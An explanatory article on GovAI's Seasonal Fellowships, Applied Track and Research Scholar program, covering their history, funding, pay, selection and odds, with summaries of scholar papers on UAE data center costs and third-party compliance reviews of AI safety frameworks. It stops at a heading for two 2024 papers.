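# The GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships and Research Scholar Program

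## GovAI and the origins of its programs

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organization with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study how governments, companies and other institutions make decisions about artificial intelligence, and run programs that bring new people into that work. The largest program, the Seasonal Fellowship, is full-time and lasts three months. Another, the Research Scholar position, lasts a year.

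Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, described AI governance in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, as the problem of working out which global norms, policies and institutions would best steer advanced AI toward beneficial uses. Much of the work is more practical. In the year that GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers, its researchers compared the cost of building a data center in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and proposed ways for outsiders to check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. One of them, Luca Righetti, built a simple model of bioterrorism risk. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled a further ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them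 plan an attack.

### Why GovAI trains people

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, writes in its report for 2025 that decision-makers often lack basic information about what current AI systems can do, and that they lack a full picture of their policy options. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that their institutions, especially government bodies, are short of expert staff. GovAI's research is meant to help with the first two problems, and its talent programs with the third.

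GovAI has made the same argument for several years. In 2023, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that leading institutions now felt pressure to act but were struggling to hire or train the experts they needed. A year later, in the *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he wrote that governments and AI companies were making increasingly consequential decisions while understaffed.

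Garfinkel reports the shortage as an insider and cites no vacancy figures. The closest thing to evidence is GovAI's remark in 2024 that it was seeing more openings for AI governance jobs than ever before, but it gave no count. Applications to the fellowship rose from 670 in 2023 to 18,000 in 2025, but that shows how many people want to enter the field, not how many employers are looking for them. If there is a shortage, it is probably one of expertise rather than interest, which a training program could address.

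### From Yale to an independent nonprofit

GovAI has dated its founding to both 2016 and 2018. The Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale University in 2016. An Oxford program succeeded it in 2017 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center that studied large-scale risks to humanity. GovAI's 2021 announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, uses the 2018 date, while its recent call for applicants, *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, traces the organization to Yale in 2016.

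In 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Its main statement of purpose that year was a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), which started from the premises that AI is a general-purpose technology, that progress could be rapid, and that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategically important areas within decades. The agenda then set out questions that might prove pivotal, with references for each. Dafoe wrote it to orient researchers who were new to the subject, so it also served as early recruitment. GovAI itself has since credited the agenda with helping to define the field.

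GovAI left Oxford in 2021 after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior role. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research center depended on his position there. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit, which it had already been considering, partly because a nonprofit would have less administrative overhead and partly because most of its community worked outside Oxford. Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, became acting director, and Dafoe moved into an advisory role as president.

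One reader of the announcement objected that an organization with a DeepMind employee among its leaders would have a severe conflict of interest over the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that it planned to ensure that no one sector (industry, policy or academia) held a majority on its board, and to have people step aside from decisions in which they had a stake. The objection was reasonable, because GovAI's researchers advise AI companies on their safety policies and some of its alumni go to work for them. It has less force now because Dafoe left the board in 2024 and the current staff list, GovAI's *Team*, includes him only as an affiliate.

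For its first years outside Oxford, GovAI was not a separate legal entity and relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives donations for a project and handles its administration. Its first sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In later reports, GovAI names its sponsor as Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Separating from Effective Ventures took much of 2024. According to GovAI, the result was a US parent with 501(c)(3) charitable tax status and a British subsidiary, wholly controlled by the parent, that is a nonprofit company limited by guarantee. The advisory board became a formal board of directors.

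In April 2025 GovAI moved from Oxford to a larger office in King's Cross, central London, which put it closer to policymakers and gave it room for bigger groups of fellows. In early 2024 it had hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington, and thought a permanent team might follow. By the end of 2025 it had run a fellowship in Washington, taken on two Research Scholars to work on US policy, and begun setting up an office there for its fellows and longer-term researchers.

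### How each program began

GovAI's predecessors were looking for junior people before the fellowship existed. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised an AI Policy and Governance internship when GovAI was still the Governance of AI Program. The fellowship began in 2019, when GovAI received over 250 applications and took five fellows for the summer. GovAI planned spring and summer groups for 2020, but at the end of that year it reported one further round, with seven fellows and an acceptance rate of around 5%. After relaunching as a nonprofit, GovAI described the fellowship as a twice-yearly program for junior researchers.

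In a generous farewell to Emma Bluemke, who left in the period up to spring 2024, GovAI credited her with building the fellowship up from "a four-person cohort with very little structure". The first cohort had five members, so this must have been a later one. Bluemke had managed GovAI's research operations for about two years, so the four-person cohort most likely dates from around 2022, just after GovAI left Oxford. GovAI wrote that fellows had previously had little support beyond a supervisor, and that under Bluemke they got regular question-and-answer sessions, career planning advice and chances to do hands-on policy work. The number of fellows doubled from 12 in 2022 to 24 in 2023.

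Bluemke went to the AI company Anthropic. Valerie Belu, a political scientist who had taught at Oxford, took over the fellowship in early 2024 and became GovAI's director of talent in June 2025. The fellowship grew faster under her, with 36 fellows in 2024 and either 74 or 81 in 2025. GovAI gives both figures for 2025 in the same report without explaining the difference.

The start date of the Research Scholar position is less certain. Around the beginning of 2022, GovAI was advertising for a chief of staff, Research Fellows and summer fellows, with no mention of scholars. By spring 2024, members of the first cohort of scholars had finished and taken other jobs. Since the position lasts a year, that cohort probably began in 2022 or early 2023. GovAI designed the role to support the careers of researchers and practitioners while they did work that was valuable in itself. From early on, some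 scholars spent part of their year on secondment to a government department or an international body while GovAI employed them.

GovAI next created the DC Fellowship, a Washington version of the fellowship for people pursuing careers in US AI policy. In the first call, *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, GovAI asked applicants to choose between starting in September 2025 and starting in January 2026, but the first group started in October 2025. GovAI describes the DC Fellowship as bipartisan and recruits people of differing political backgrounds, which it does not stress in its London calls.

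The newest addition is the Applied Track, which GovAI tried out in London in summer 2026. Until then, every fellow had done research, which GovAI now offers as the Research Track. But GovAI saw rising demand in the field for people who work in communications, operations, events, fundraising, and research and program management. The Applied Track gives people with experience of such work elsewhere three months on a practical project. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* invited applications for a second round. GovAI originally argued that the field was short of experts, and it now holds that the field lacks organizers as well as analysts.

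GovAI has also run some smaller programs. It piloted an eight-week Policy Program for current and future US policy practitioners in 2023, and ran a longer, part-time version in 2025 that 16 people completed. It also tried a mentorship scheme for women entering the field.

### Seasonal Fellow, Research Scholar, Research Fellow

GovAI uses the word "fellow" for both its shortest and its longest appointments, so the titles are easy to mix up.

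| Title | Length | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellow | Three months, normally full-time | People new to AI governance, from undergraduates to professionals changing fields |
| Research Scholar | Twelve months, fixed term | Researchers and practitioners still building their expertise, on a visiting basis |
| Research Fellow | Two years, renewable | Researchers with substantial experience, as members of staff |

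Seasonal Fellows include Summer and Winter Fellows, as well as people in the DC Fellowship and on the Applied Track. GovAI's staff list includes Research Scholars but not Seasonal Fellows, who come for a single project. *Research Scholar*, GovAI's advertisement for the role, offers Scholars the freedom to take on many different projects, such as doing policy or technical research, advising policymakers, or starting a new organization.

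Research Fellows are more experienced than Research Scholars. GovAI's *Research Fellow* posting calls for a substantial record of research and directs people with less experience to the Research Scholar position. Under another posting for the same job, Research Fellows also contribute to GovAI's research strategy and help assess candidates for the scholar and fellow roles, duties that no visitor has. Applicants for Research Scholar and Research Fellow use the same form. GovAI currently lists 14 Research Scholars, four Research Fellows and four Senior Research Fellows.

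Some people move from one GovAI role to the next. Lennart Heim, who became known for his work on regulating AI through computing hardware, arrived with limited experience as a Winter Fellow, then became a Research Scholar and joined the research staff within about two years. In 2025 GovAI made three former scholars Research Fellows. The Future of Humanity Institute announced its own Research Scholars Program in 2018. That program, which may appear in older material, was separate from GovAI's.

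### Who pays

GovAI is funded by donations, and its most important donor has been Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which was already supporting the Centre while it was at Oxford. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page, it had given nearly $3 million by July 2022, compared with a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. In spring 2024 GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and expected a new commitment from it to cover most of the next two years' expenses. Other donors have included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and various individuals, some of them anonymous. In its recent reports GovAI names its main donors but not the amounts they gave, so an outsider cannot work out Coefficient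 Giving's present share.

GovAI treats this dependence as a weakness. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 to widen its support, then announced the same plan for 2025, but nobody on its current staff list has that title. At the start of 2022, its position was that it did not accept funding from private companies, including AI companies.

GovAI's spending grew from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 total went on staff costs, which include payments to Seasonal Fellows as well as the salaries of researchers, managers and operations staff. Roughly 20% went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. The rest covered expenses such as contractors, events and travel.

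These totals are for the whole organization. GovAI's annual reports do not split them by program, and it has published no cost per fellow. Dividing the 2025 total by the number of fellows gives about $150,000 each, but that figure is nearly useless because the total also covered some 40 full-time staff and all of GovAI's research and policy work. The cost per fellow is at least the stipend, which is $21,000 for the DC Fellowship in winter 2027. Supervision, desks, workshops and the review of thousands of applications add an undisclosed amount. A donor deciding whether ten more fellows would do more good than another staff researcher would have to ask GovAI for the figures.

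## Choosing a program and applying

People who are new to AI governance can join GovAI in four main ways: through the Research Track or the Applied Track in London, through the DC Fellowship in Washington, or as a Research Scholar for a year. The choice depends mostly on the kind of work an applicant wants to do afterwards, though money or visas can also decide it. The terms below apply to the fellowships starting in January 2027 and the scholar position GovAI advertised in July 2026.

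| | Research Track | Applied Track | DC Fellowship | Research Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A research project of the fellow's choice | A practical project that GovAI or a partner proposes | A research project of the fellow's choice, in a program about US policy | A year of research, policy advice or applied work |
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 months, non-renewable |
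| Place | London, in person | London, in person | Washington, in person | Preferably London or Washington |
| Pay | £12,000 | £12,000 | $21,000 | Typically £75,000–£103,500 in London, $100,000–$165,000 in Washington |
| Visa support | Three-month UK work visa | Three-month UK work visa | None: applicants need the right to work in the US | UK visa; US visa only in exceptional cases |
| Suitable candidates | People who want jobs producing or using research | People who want jobs in operations, communications, program management and similar areas | People who want careers in US AI policy, including undergraduates | People who already know something about AI governance and have relevant expertise |

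GovAI directs people who want to do policy research, or explain research to policymakers, to the Research Track, because its researchers do their own policy engagement. The name "Applied Track" can therefore mislead someone who hopes to brief ministers. The tracks do overlap, since GovAI also lists policy engagement among the jobs that the Applied Track can lead to, and one past applied project was a series of policy memos.

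The DC Fellowship has no applied version. The Research Scholar position is the most flexible of the four, and GovAI writes that some of its most effective scholars spent most of their time on applied work rather than traditional research. Another option for people who mainly want to found something is the Entrepreneur-in-Residence role, which GovAI was advertising in late 2026. It lasts one year and comes with a salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

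### Two invented applicants

For example, a civil servant who has inspected railways for the British government for twelve years might want to work out how a regulator could inspect AI companies. That is policy research, so the Research Track fits. Her department might well give her three months' leave, and she could go back if the new field did not suit her. If she already followed AI governance closely and was ready to leave her job for a year, the scholar position could suit her better, because it pays more and would give her time for a larger piece of work. It can also include a secondment to a government department, but she would gain less from that than someone who had never worked in one.

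If she wanted to train other officials, she should look at the Applied Track, because GovAI's list of past projects includes designing a course for policymakers. Her CV would be the same in both cases. The DC Fellowship would make little sense for her unless she wanted to move into American policy, even if she had the right to work in the United States.

The second applicant runs operations at a medical charity in Leeds. He handles hiring, budgets and the office, and wants to do the same work at an organization focused on AI safety. The Applied Track suits him because he can apply on the strength of his professional record, and he would leave with a finished project and some contacts in the field. Even if he lived in Chicago, he would have to apply to the London program, since the Washington one is for research. He should probably also apply directly for jobs while he waits. GovAI says operations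 staff are among the people the field most needs, and an experienced manager may not need a fellowship to get hired.

### Pay and visas

The London fellowship pays £12,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to £52,000 a year, which is less than 70% of the bottom of the typical London scholar's range. The gap is smaller in Washington, where fellows receive $21,000, equivalent to $91,000 a year, and scholars typically start at $100,000. London fellows' pay has risen slightly from the £11,000 listed in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*. GovAI also recently raised the top of the scholar range, which an earlier version of the page gave as £95,000 in London and $150,000 in Washington.

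Fellows in both cities get help with travel costs, a desk and lunch on weekdays. GovAI lists no housing allowance, so someone who keeps a home elsewhere and rents a room in central London could find the salary tight. Scholars' benefits include health insurance, a 10% employer pension contribution and 33 days of paid leave. They also get £5,000 a year for professional development and another £5,000 for childcare.

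GovAI offers to sponsor a three-month temporary work visa for its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* in London. Successful applicants who need the visa must stay in the country where they apply for it during part of the application period, which could be awkward for anyone who travels a lot for work. The DC Fellowship accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States.

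That rule is hardest on foreigners who want to work on American policy. They could study it in London, where research fellows choose their own topics. The scholar position is of limited help, because GovAI rarely sponsors US visas for scholars and prefers those who study one government's policies to live near it.

### Adjustments for senior and working applicants

All three fellowships are meant to be full-time and in person, which is difficult for a professor with a teaching load or an official who cannot leave a post for three months. In London, GovAI sometimes makes adjustments for senior candidates with "exceptional profiles". GovAI does not list the adjustments it has agreed to, but these candidates can ask by sending the fellowship team a CV and a short explanation of what they would need.

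Researchers at DC think tanks, staff in government offices and other DC professionals whose work is relevant to AI governance may be able to do the Washington fellowship part-time, for proportionally lower pay. GovAI may also be able to help people who could not otherwise afford to take part.

GovAI said in its report for 2024 that it planned to pilot a Senior Visiting Fellowship in 2025. In late 2026, a senior visitor program was still only a possible first-year project for a new member of its talent staff. However, senior people do get into the ordinary fellowship. Past groups have included senior government officials, senior academics and a nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize, according to *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advertisement from autumn 2026.

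### How GovAI selects fellows

For winter 2027, GovAI used the same three rounds for the Research Track, the Applied Track and the DC Fellowship. In the first round, candidates submitted a written application, and those who did well enough took a 20-minute (approximately) automated test of abstract reasoning that decided who advanced. The second round was a paid, remote work test in August. The third, in September, consisted of a remote interview and reference checks. GovAI expected to announce decisions in October, which left successful candidates about three months to arrange leave, housing and perhaps a visa before they started on January 18.

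The reasoning test is recent; applicants for summer 2025 did not take one. GovAI probably added it because it now has thousands of applications to sort, and an automated test costs almost nothing per person. GovAI gives no pass mark and no evidence that high scorers later do better work.

People make the later decisions. GovAI's Research Managers grade applications, conduct interviews and make recommendations at decision meetings. They also coach the fellows they helped choose. Candidates who need an early answer, or help with the application because of a disability, can contact the fellowship team. GovAI may run background checks or sanctions screening on some candidates.

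The selection process for scholars has four stages and asks for more work:

1. A written application.
2. An abstract reasoning test.
3. One or two paid work tests, which candidates do remotely. Some research areas require the second.
4. Two interviews and reference checks.

GovAI may also ask candidates for the Research Fellow job for a detailed research agenda covering their first two years.

GovAI invites outsiders to recommend people for the scholar position, and calls recommendations from its network "one of our best routes to strong candidates". It contacts the people recommended and encourages them to apply, though nothing suggests that they skip a stage of the selection process. A newcomer with a contact in the field might ask for a recommendation.

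### What GovAI looks for

GovAI assesses research fellows on four qualities, and will accept signs that a candidate could develop them:

- **Quality of work:** clear, insightful and even-handed research. GovAI puts particular weight on strong reasoning and concise writing.
- **Relevant expertise:** knowledge or skills that would help with work on AI governance. GovAI's examples include economics, cybersecurity, China studies and auditing.
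- **Judgment:** the ability to tell which research directions matter most and which are feasible.
- **Team fit:** openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career in the field.

GovAI assesses Applied Track candidates on the same four criteria but defines two of them differently. Quality means excellence in the candidate's own line of work, such as fundraising or running events, and judgment means choosing well between projects. The railway inspector would therefore need to show that she can write and reason about policy, and the operations manager that he is unusually good at operations.

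None of the four programs requires a degree, but GovAI expects the most promising research fellows to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. An applicant without a degree would need a strong record of work instead. Only the DC Fellowship's call explicitly welcomes undergraduates.

GovAI expects more of new scholars than of new fellows. Scholars must already have some familiarity with AI governance, some expertise in a relevant subject and a record of excellent work or impressive results. They must also explain convincingly how the year would help them have a large impact. GovAI has hired some scholars with less experience. Fellows can arrive knowing little about the field and spend their first two weeks exploring it before choosing a project. Someone who cannot yet say what they would do with a year is probably better off applying for a fellowship.

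### Deadlines

By December 5, 2026, GovAI had closed applications for every 2027 fellowship and for the scholar position.

| Program | Dates | Application deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2027 fellowships | January 18 to April 9, 2027 | July 12, 2026 for the Applied Track; the other two have also closed |
| Research Scholar | 12 months | Probably August 16, 2026; now closed |
| Summer 2027 fellowships | June 7 to August 27, 2027 | November 22, 2026 for all three; now closed |

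The Research Track and DC Fellowship probably had the same July deadline as the Applied Track, since all three held their work tests in August. Scholar applications probably closed on August 16. According to Fundit's *GOVAI Research Fellows*, a copy of GovAI's advertisement, that was the deadline for the Research Fellow position, and scholars used the same form.

GovAI lists no upcoming rounds, but people can register their interest through a form on its website. If it keeps to the 2026 calendar, the next fellowship deadline will be in about July 2027, for a January 2028 start, and the next scholar deadline will be in August 2027. These dates are only a guide, because GovAI has moved its deadlines before. Applications for the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* were due by March 1, 2026, but those for summer 2027 were due by November 2026. The Entrepreneur-in-Residence role has no deadline, because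 GovAI considers expressions of interest as they arrive.

### The odds of getting in

GovAI's annual reports show that applications have grown much faster than places since 2023.

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.45% |

These percentages are rough, mainly because some of the fellows counted in a given year applied the year before. Winter fellows apply in one year and start in the next, while some summer fellows have applied and started in the same year. This matters most for 2024, when applications rose more than fourteenfold. Many of that year's applicants were competing for places in 2025, when about twice as many were available, so their chances were probably better than 0.37%.

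GovAI gives two counts of fellows for 2025, which makes the share a little more uncertain. The lower count, 74, would make it 0.41%. That count is from Garfinkel's introduction to the report and covers the "full-time" program, so part-time fellows in Washington might explain the difference, though GovAI does not say so. The higher count matches the growth rates in the rest of the report.

GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026. It has not yet published a final count, but its autumn job advertisements suggest it came close. The London advertisement lists nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, and an acceptance rate of 0.5%. The Washington one, *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, lists more than 100 participants a year across the whole program and an acceptance rate of 0.2% for Washington.

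The two acceptance rates are hard to reconcile with the total. London takes 80 to 100 fellows a year, so a 0.5% rate would imply 16,000 to 20,000 applications. A single Washington group of about 20, at 0.2%, would imply another 10,000. Many people may apply in both cities and be counted once in GovAI's total, or the rates may come from different rounds. Either way, Washington seems harder to get into, even though only people with the right to work in the United States can apply.

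An average is also a poor guide to any one person's chances. The 18,000 applications include those GovAI rejected at the first stage, and GovAI has not published how many candidates reach the work test or the interview. A well-qualified applicant must have better odds than one in 200, but nobody outside GovAI can say how much better.

GovAI's annual reports for 2023 to 2025 give no application figures for the scholar position, so its acceptance rate can't be calculated. GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and planned for 18 to 20 in 2026. Those totals include people who started the year before, so they overstate the number of openings. GovAI names only 11 new scholars in its report for 2025.

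## Carrying out a project, and what fellows and scholars have produced

Fellows on the Research Track have twelve weeks to find a question, answer it and write up the answer. In the winter 2027 round, they spend the first two weeks exploring and the remaining ten, from February 1 to April 9, on the project.

### From a topic to a proposal

Fellows choose their own topics. In the first two weeks they discuss possible projects with a supervisor, a Research Manager and other people at GovAI, and then settle on a proposal. They also choose a format, such as a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, and GovAI staff advise each fellow on which would be most valuable.

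The invented railway inspector, who wanted to work out how a regulator could inspect AI companies, would probably find her question too big. It covers what inspectors could demand to see, what standard they would apply and what would happen to a company that failed to meet it. If she kept only the first part, she could compare the records train operators keep for inspectors with those AI companies are likely to have, and finish a memo for British officials by April. A journal article would take longer, because peer review alone can last for months.

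Fellows divide their ten weeks between the project and other activities. GovAI runs weekly seminars on the field, question-and-answer sessions with experts, skills workshops, and work-in-progress meetings where fellows comment on each other's work. In Washington, it also holds networking happy hours. Many fellows are also looking for their next job. A newcomer may get more out of all this than out of the paper, but it leaves less time for the project.

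### Supervisors and Research Managers

Each fellow has a supervisor and a Research Manager. The supervisor, a researcher from GovAI or its network, is mainly responsible for feedback on the work. The Research Manager meets the fellow every week, makes sure there are clear goals and a timetable, and helps with the job search.

In Washington, a Research Manager looks after about ten fellows, roughly half the group. In London, each manager has 10 to 15 of the 40 to 50 fellows, according to GovAI, so each round needs three to five managers. A manager with 15 fellows has 15 meetings a week, and also runs workshops and chairs expert sessions.

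GovAI prefers but does not require research experience for its Research Managers in London, even though their job includes commenting on research plans and drafts. A fellow whose supervisor is busy or badly matched therefore can't assume that the manager will be able to judge a technical argument.

Research Managers pair supervisors with incoming fellows, who settle on a proposal only after two weeks in the program, so the match can be a bad one. For example, someone who arrives to study export controls and switches to auditing may have the wrong supervisor by February. GovAI does not explain what happens in such cases, but fellows can get advice from other people in the office. Many supervisors probably come from outside GovAI. Mentoring junior researchers is part of a Research Fellow's job, but GovAI lists only eight Research Fellows and Senior Research Fellows, while London and Washington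 together host 60 to 70 Seasonal Fellows at a time.

### What fits into three months

Some fellows in the summer of 2025 took up new subjects and others extended their earlier work, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). Extending earlier work is safer because the fellow has already done much of the reading, but it may be less useful to someone who came to GovAI to change fields.

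*2026 AI Policy Fellows*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's list of people on its own fellowship, includes a good example of a project of the right size. One of them, who had previously worked at the Foreign Office, spent a recent GovAI Winter Fellowship studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The material is public and the number of essays is limited, so someone who reads Chinese could learn something new from it in ten weeks.

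Projects that depend on other people are riskier. A fellow who needs interviews with officials or AI company staff may wait a month for replies, and one who needs company data may never get it. The subject can also change during the project. For example, a memo on a draft law loses most of its value if legislators rewrite the draft in week nine. Since supervisors and other fellows need time to comment, a fellow probably needs a complete draft by about week eight.

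GovAI's annual report for 2025 does not give the share of fellows who finished their projects or published them. Some valuable projects may never be published, because a private memo to the right official can do more good than a blog post. But without a completion rate, outsiders can't tell how often three months is too short to finish a project.

### The change in the Applied Track

GovAI originally planned to let Applied Track fellows choose their own projects too. The first call for applicants, *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, offered them a mentor, two weeks of exploration and ten weeks of work. GovAI was open to almost any project that would help a fellow prepare for a non-research career in the field.

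By the time the first group had started, other organizations were proposing projects. In summer 2026 these included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, FAR.AI, the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In its call for winter 2027, GovAI no longer promised fellows a free choice of project and said that it or its partners had pitched the projects. Its advertisement for a London Research Manager, from the same year, still refers to projects of the fellows' choice, so fellows may be able to choose from a list.

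GovAI has not explained the change, but an obvious reason is that a fellow may not know which AI safety organizations need help, or with what. The operations manager from Leeds, the other invented applicant, knows how to run an office but would have had two weeks to find this out under the original plan. Now an organization can bring him a problem it already has, such as automating its internal workflows. GovAI lists that among past applied projects, along with running a series of events, managing a policy engagement project and developing an AI safety organization's brand.

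A project with a client is also more likely to get used, though the fellow has less control over it. Partners seem to benefit, since GovAI pays the fellows and its calls mention no charge to the host. GovAI's November 2026 list of partners also included Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which both fund GovAI, so some fellows may spend their three months working for one of its donors. That could be excellent experience, but GovAI ought to tell applicants how it chooses between partners' proposals.

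### The scholar's year

Research Scholars have four times as long as fellows, and more freedom. GovAI says they usually meet their supervisor every week or two. They also have a separate mentor, who may be an outside expert or someone else on GovAI's staff. GovAI does not define the mentor's job, but presumably it is to give broader advice than a supervisor who is reading drafts. Scholars also get help from a Research Manager and present unfinished work to the team.

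Scholars in 2025 worked on British, American and EU policy, national security, risk management, threat modeling and technical governance. In its July 2026 advertisement, GovAI suggested that those who prefer applied work could organize events or teach policymakers about AI.

A year also gives a scholar time to follow one project with another. Aidan Homewood, who joined as a scholar in 2025, was the lead author of a paper that came out in May on independent reviews of AI companies. He then worked with GovAI staff on a second paper, about companies that judge the risk of their own models by comparing them with competitors' models. The team was concerned that a company could weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a model. A Seasonal Fellow would have had to leave after the first paper or finish the second unpaid.

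Scholars can also go on secondment. In 2025, GovAI placed people part-time or full-time at institutions including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy. Two people supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI reports that secondments increased that year, but does not say how many there were or how many of the people were scholars.

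Secondments are the hardest part of the program to assess. Officials and secondees draft documents together, mostly without bylines, so an outsider can rarely trace a decision to one secondee.

### Whose work is it?

It is hard to know how much credit the programs deserve for published work. GovAI's report for 2025 lists 28 publications, reports and working papers without marking which authors were fellows, scholars or permanent staff. Four of the 28 name at least one of the 11 scholars who joined that year, and only Amelia Michael's report on data centers was written by one of them alone. Some scholars had started before 2025, so the total for all scholars could be higher. Other entries are large collaborations, including a 44-author paper on risks from interacting AI systems.

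Few of the year's roughly 80 Seasonal Fellows can have work on that list, so most of their projects must have appeared elsewhere, gone privately to their intended readers or stayed unpublished. The list is therefore a fair guide to GovAI's research but a poor guide to its fellows' work.

### Is it cheaper to build data centers in the Emirates?

Michael's report came out on December 22, 2025. She had joined that year on a 12-month contract, so she was almost certainly still a scholar.

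American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud-computing networks, have been looking at sites in the United Arab Emirates. In GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, Michael examined whether building there is cheaper by estimating the cost of building and running the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the UAE and the United States.

The totals came out about the same. Construction costs more in the United States, and permits cause delays. But energy is cheaper there, despite the Emirates' oil and gas, and the US also has a more suitable natural environment and an established data center industry. If the estimates are right, companies must have other reasons for going to the Gulf. Michael suggests subsidies, the hope that costs there will fall, business deals that might follow an investment, and insurance against delays at home.

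She calls the estimates provisional. Public data were scarce, and nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the Emirates. The model also leaves out differences in how long a very large site waits for a grid connection, which matter a lot because a company racing its competitors may be willing to pay more to open a year earlier. Michael's result is good evidence against the idea that the Emirates are simply cheaper, but much weaker evidence that they have no advantage at all.

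The project had some use in policy work. GovAI talked to policymakers in 2025 about the cost of building American data centers, though it does not report any decision that changed as a result. The acknowledgments in a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on computing power include Michael, which suggests that other researchers consulted her. According to GovAI's *Amelia Michael* page, she now studies robotics policy elsewhere.

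### Do AI companies follow their own safety policies?

Homewood's paper had 14 authors, from GovAI and six other organizations. They included Ben Garfinkel and John Lidiard, who also joined as a scholar in 2025. Homewood was the lead and corresponding author and used a GovAI address, so he was probably already a scholar when the paper came out.

By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping catastrophic risks from their most capable models at an acceptable level. Outsiders could read the frameworks but could not easily find out whether the companies followed them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies let an independent reviewer check. The paper drew on research into auditing in industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power to compare ways of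 running a review, but did not test one at an AI company.

Their case for reviews rests partly on earlier studies, which found that employees who expect an audit tend to perform better and may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also stay silent for fear of retaliation, and reviewers who want to keep a large client may be too generous. Secrets could also leak through reviews. Homewood and his co-authors cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure appears to cover outside firms of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of the risk from reviewers in particular.

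No existing type of firm is ideal for the job. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and protect confidential material, but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had not done this kind of review. Homewood and colleagues therefore favor combining an accounting firm with AI specialists for the two more demanding versions of the review. Their own organizations included METR, which could get work from such an arrangement.

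They offer companies three levels of review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in relevant subjects |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | The same documents, internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus evidence from day-to-day operations and technical systems |
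| Test | The framework as written | A short set of specific controls | A full set of specific controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Response to failures | No delays | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

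The minimalist version seems too weak to be worth much. A company could fail the review, announce only that it had taken place, and release its next model on schedule. This might do harm, because the public would probably assume the company had passed. The more ambitious version fixes the worst of these problems, since the company has to publish the overall result.

Even a thorough review checks only whether a company keeps its promises, not whether the promises are good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The authors treat the quality of the promises as a separate question, which Lidiard was working on in another paper. They also warn that vague promises turn reviews into box-ticking. Anthropic's framework, for example, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so a reviewer could not find it in breach for failing to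 do so. They recommend stating the conditions under which a company must act.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews before the paper appeared, so those promises can't be credited to it. GovAI researchers advised companies on their frameworks in 2025 and planned more work on auditing in 2026, when new rules in California, New York and the EU were imposing legal duties on companies. GovAI's report for 2025 names no company that had adopted one of the three levels. The paper is probably most useful as a practical guide for people designing reviews. The railway inspector could start with it, but might well ask why a company should choose and pay the firm that reviews it.

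### Two papers from 2024

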